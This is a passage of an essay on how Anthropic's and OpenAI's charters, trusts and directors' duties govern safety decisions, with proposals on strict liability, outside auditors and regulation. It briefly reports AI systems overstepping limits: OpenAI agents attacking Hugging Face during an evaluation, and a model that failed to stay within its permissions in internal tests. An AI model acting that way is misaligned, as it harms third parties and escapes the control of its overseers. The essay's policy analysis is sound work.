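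Anthropic's purpose, according to its certificate of incorporation, is "to responsibly develop and maintain advanced AI for the long term benefit of humanity". Its directors balance that purpose against the interests of investors and of people its conduct affects, on every subject, including safety. The company warned investors that the directors may not resolve conflicts between these interests in shareholders' favour. In a draft prospectus seen by Reuters and reported in The Standard, Anthropic acknowledged that its decisions might lower the value of its shares.

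In the earlier example, a delay would save shareholders $600 million and cost them $1 billion. Anthropic's directors could approve it, but the $400 million net loss would count against it. OpenAI's directors would have to ignore both figures, so a rise in the price of AI shares couldn't change their decision. OpenAI's rule therefore fits much better than Anthropic's with the view that danger to the public is the moral ground for restraint.

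However, the rule is only as protective as the mission, which is to ensure that AGI "benefits all of humanity". Fortune reports that OpenAI changed its mission statement six times in nine years of tax filings and removed the last reference to safety in the 2025 form. A board that expected a dangerous model to cure many diseases could approve it on the mission alone, because a model can benefit humanity on balance and still wrong the people it kills. Directors could also bring money back into the decision by arguing that the mission needs revenue.

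The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, testified that it had twice formally asked OpenAI to delay models. However, *Not For Private Gain* complains that OpenAI hasn't disclosed what counts as a "safety and security" decision, and found no sign that the committee has its own staff. Apart from Kolter, all the non-profit's directors also sit on the company's board. Before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, employees had linked suspicious activity to the evaluation involved and advised that there was no need to stop it. The critics don't know whether anyone told the committee, and a rule about how directors must reason can't affect decisions that never reach them.

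Unusually, the directors of OpenAI's non-profit, unlike those of the PBC, owe duties to its "public beneficiaries". The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) identifies these beneficiaries as "all of humanity" and the state's attorney general as their representative. The attorney general can therefore make demands on humanity's behalf without owning shares. But nobody outside Delaware, which has about a million residents, can vote for her or make her act.

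Anthropic relies on people inside the company to protect the public. Its seven founders jointly control a share with 50.1% of the general vote, so investors can't outvote them. A Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose five trustees are supposed to have no financial stake in the company's performance, elects four directors, a majority of the board. La Nación adds that one of the four needs the consent of a committee that the founders will probably control. The commentator thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. As Anthropic described the trust in 2023, the company and large groups of long-standing stockholders could enforce its terms, but the public could not. The founders and trustees can protect the public from impatient investors, but the public can't remove them if they fail to.

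In corporate and charity law, the arrangements compare like this:

| | Ordinary corporation | Anthropic | OpenAI, on safety and security |
|---|---|---|---|
| What must directors consider? | The company's interests | Investors, the public benefit and affected people | Only the mission |
| Do directors owe the public a duty? | No | No | The non-profit's directors do |
| Who can hold them to it? | Shareholders | Shareholders with $2 million of stock | Shareholders with 2% of the stock, and state attorneys general over the non-profit |

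### The reasons firms gave in 2026

Before AI shares fell, Amodei argued in his September essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier", that an extra year or two for safety research could "greatly reduce the risk that something goes seriously wrong" (quoted in Moran, 2026, *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street*). That reason had nothing to do with Anthropic's value. But on thezvi's reading of the prospectus, Anthropic will admit outside evaluators even if other companies don't, and will slow down only if the whole industry does.

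A firm that cared about its market share would set that condition, but so might one that cared about the public and feared that slowing down alone would give the lead to a more careless rival.

Anthropic also told investors that it had decided against some "commercially attractive" products, such as image and video generators, to keep computing power for its "research and safety priorities". Investors can't tell from this explanation how much of the decision came from concern for safety and how much was an ordinary business choice about scarce chips.

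In late September, OpenAI shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, a decision CNA attributes to security concerns. Reuters, citing *The Wall Street Journal*, reported that in internal tests the model didn't reliably stay within what it had permission to do. Such a result would alarm directors equally whether they feared for people's lives or feared lawsuits.

OpenAI's statement about its training pause is similar. Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division* reports that Florida asked a judge in September to bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight. A spokesperson then said that OpenAI had paused training its most capable models and wouldn't resume until it had more safeguards. The promise refers to safety, but OpenAI also had an interest in winning the case.

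A firm's stated reasons are weak evidence of its motives, partly because the law encourages firms to give particular reasons. OpenAI's certificate forbids directors to cite profit in a safety decision, so they will record a reason based on the mission whatever their motives. Anthropic had good reason to warn investors that it might put its purpose first, because investors have a harder time suing over something they knew when they bought the shares. Restraint would be stronger evidence of a firm's motives if the firm held back again when it had more to lose and no court was scrutinizing its decision.

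Statements are better evidence of what a firm knew. The *Los Angeles Times* column *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* quotes a warning in the company's prospectus that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to society". Anthropic gave that warning to people deciding whether to buy its shares, who could decline, unlike everyone else the risk threatens. But having published it, the company can hardly claim later that it didn't see the danger.

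### Suing without owning shares

On 12 November 2026, a group of non-profits that included Public Citizen sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco, citing remarks by Amodei and Musk about the possible destruction of civilisation. They accused the firms of creating a public nuisance and asked the court to block further development of the most advanced models under California's law against unfair business practices. The non-profits did not need to own $2 million of stock in any of the firms to sue. It is unclear whether a court will accept that these laws cover a catastrophe that hasn't happened.

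Leo Strine, a former chief justice of Delaware, thinks the public needs protection from outside the company. In *Using Experience Smartly to Ensure a Better Future*, Strine (2025) rejects the theory that shareholders profit only after a company has met everyone else's legitimate claims. Companies that sold tobacco, asbestos and leaded petrol paid out profits for years, and many shareholders kept more than they had invested while victims were not fully compensated. He also thinks large investment institutions push companies towards quick profits, even though the people whose savings they invest suffer as taxpayers, consumers and neighbours when companies cause harm.

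Strine compares regulation to refereeing. When a football referee doesn't call fouls, even the cleanest players start committing them to survive. A law that applied to both Aster and Beacon would answer the worry that a careful firm only loses customers to a careless one. He therefore wants countries to cooperate, so that firms can't escape regulation by moving, and tighter limits on what companies spend to influence legislators.

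He would also make AI firms strictly liable at first, so they would pay for the harm they caused even if victims couldn't prove carelessness. Later, a firm might get a defence if it had reliable evidence that its system was safe, and safer than human judgment alone. If a subsidiary couldn't pay, courts should look up the chain of ownership for a company that could, and if there were none, the individual investors should pay. The first version of the investor argument was so weak because shareholders' losses were capped, and these rules would raise that cap.

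Strict liability gives investors a financial reason for caution because victims have a claim against the firm. That claim is the moral ground for restraint, and investors' self-interest helps enforce it.

But no firm can pay for the largest disasters. Suppose a company worth $1.1 trillion caused a million deaths and a court valued each life at $10 million. The company could pay only 11% of the $10 trillion in damages. If the disaster had a 1% chance, the expected harm would be $100 billion, but the expected cost to the company would be only $11 billion. Courts also commonly base part of the compensation for a death on lost earnings, so a poor farmer's family would get less than an engineer's. For catastrophic risks, legislators would have to require safety tests before release instead of relying on compensation afterwards.

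Somebody also has to check the tests. People can't object to a danger they don't know about, and a firm that decides for itself how to measure its benefit to humanity will probably rate itself well. An outside auditor would help, depending on who hires it. Before the 2008 crisis, banks paid rating agencies to assess their mortgage securities, and the agencies gave many of them top ratings. An auditor that is appointed and paid by a regulator and publishes its findings would have less reason to please the firm.

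### Whom governments leave out

Governments neglect people too. The Trump administration has so far declined to regulate AI on a large scale, partly because it fears falling behind China. People in other countries have no vote on that decision, and American courts may not hear their claims if they are harmed. After a gas leak at a plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984, an American judge sent the survivors' claims against the plant's American parent company, Union Carbide, to the Indian courts. The company settled in 1989 for $470 million.

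Future people can't vote. Wales has had a commissioner for future generations since 2016, who reviews public bodies' decisions and makes recommendations but can't overrule them.

A defender of the portfolio argument could say that governments and investors are therefore in the same position. Both protect outsiders when a danger threatens everyone, and both may ignore a cassava disease in Africa. This is a good objection to the view that national law is enough. But a voter's influence doesn't formally depend on wealth, and a subsistence farmer has a vote in his own country's elections. Governments can also sign treaties and let foreigners sue. Strine hopes that the United States, the EU and other, mostly rich, members of the OECD will cooperate. That would protect far more people than Delaware can represent, though Chad would still be unrepresented.

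### Who may judge humanity's good

Making directors responsible for the public's interest raises Friedman's old complaint that nobody elected them. In the draft that Reuters saw, Anthropic called its founders "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". Sarah Kreps, who directs a technology policy institute at Cornell University, told La Nación that people in Silicon Valley really believe their work is good for humanity and might not ask the right questions about how to measure that.

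This is a serious objection to a charter that tells directors to pursue humanity's benefit, because it lets them endanger people for what they believe is those people's own good. The objection has much less force against a charter that forbids directors to release a model that fails a safety test. Directors don't need humanity's permission to avoid endangering it, just as the taxi driver doesn't need his passengers' permission to stop at the bridge.

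Delaying a model can also lead to deaths if it would have helped cure a disease, so someone still has to decide how much danger is too much. Directors shouldn't make that decision. Legislators could set the limit after hearing from people on both sides of the question, and could give anyone endangered by a breach the right to sue, even if they own no shares.
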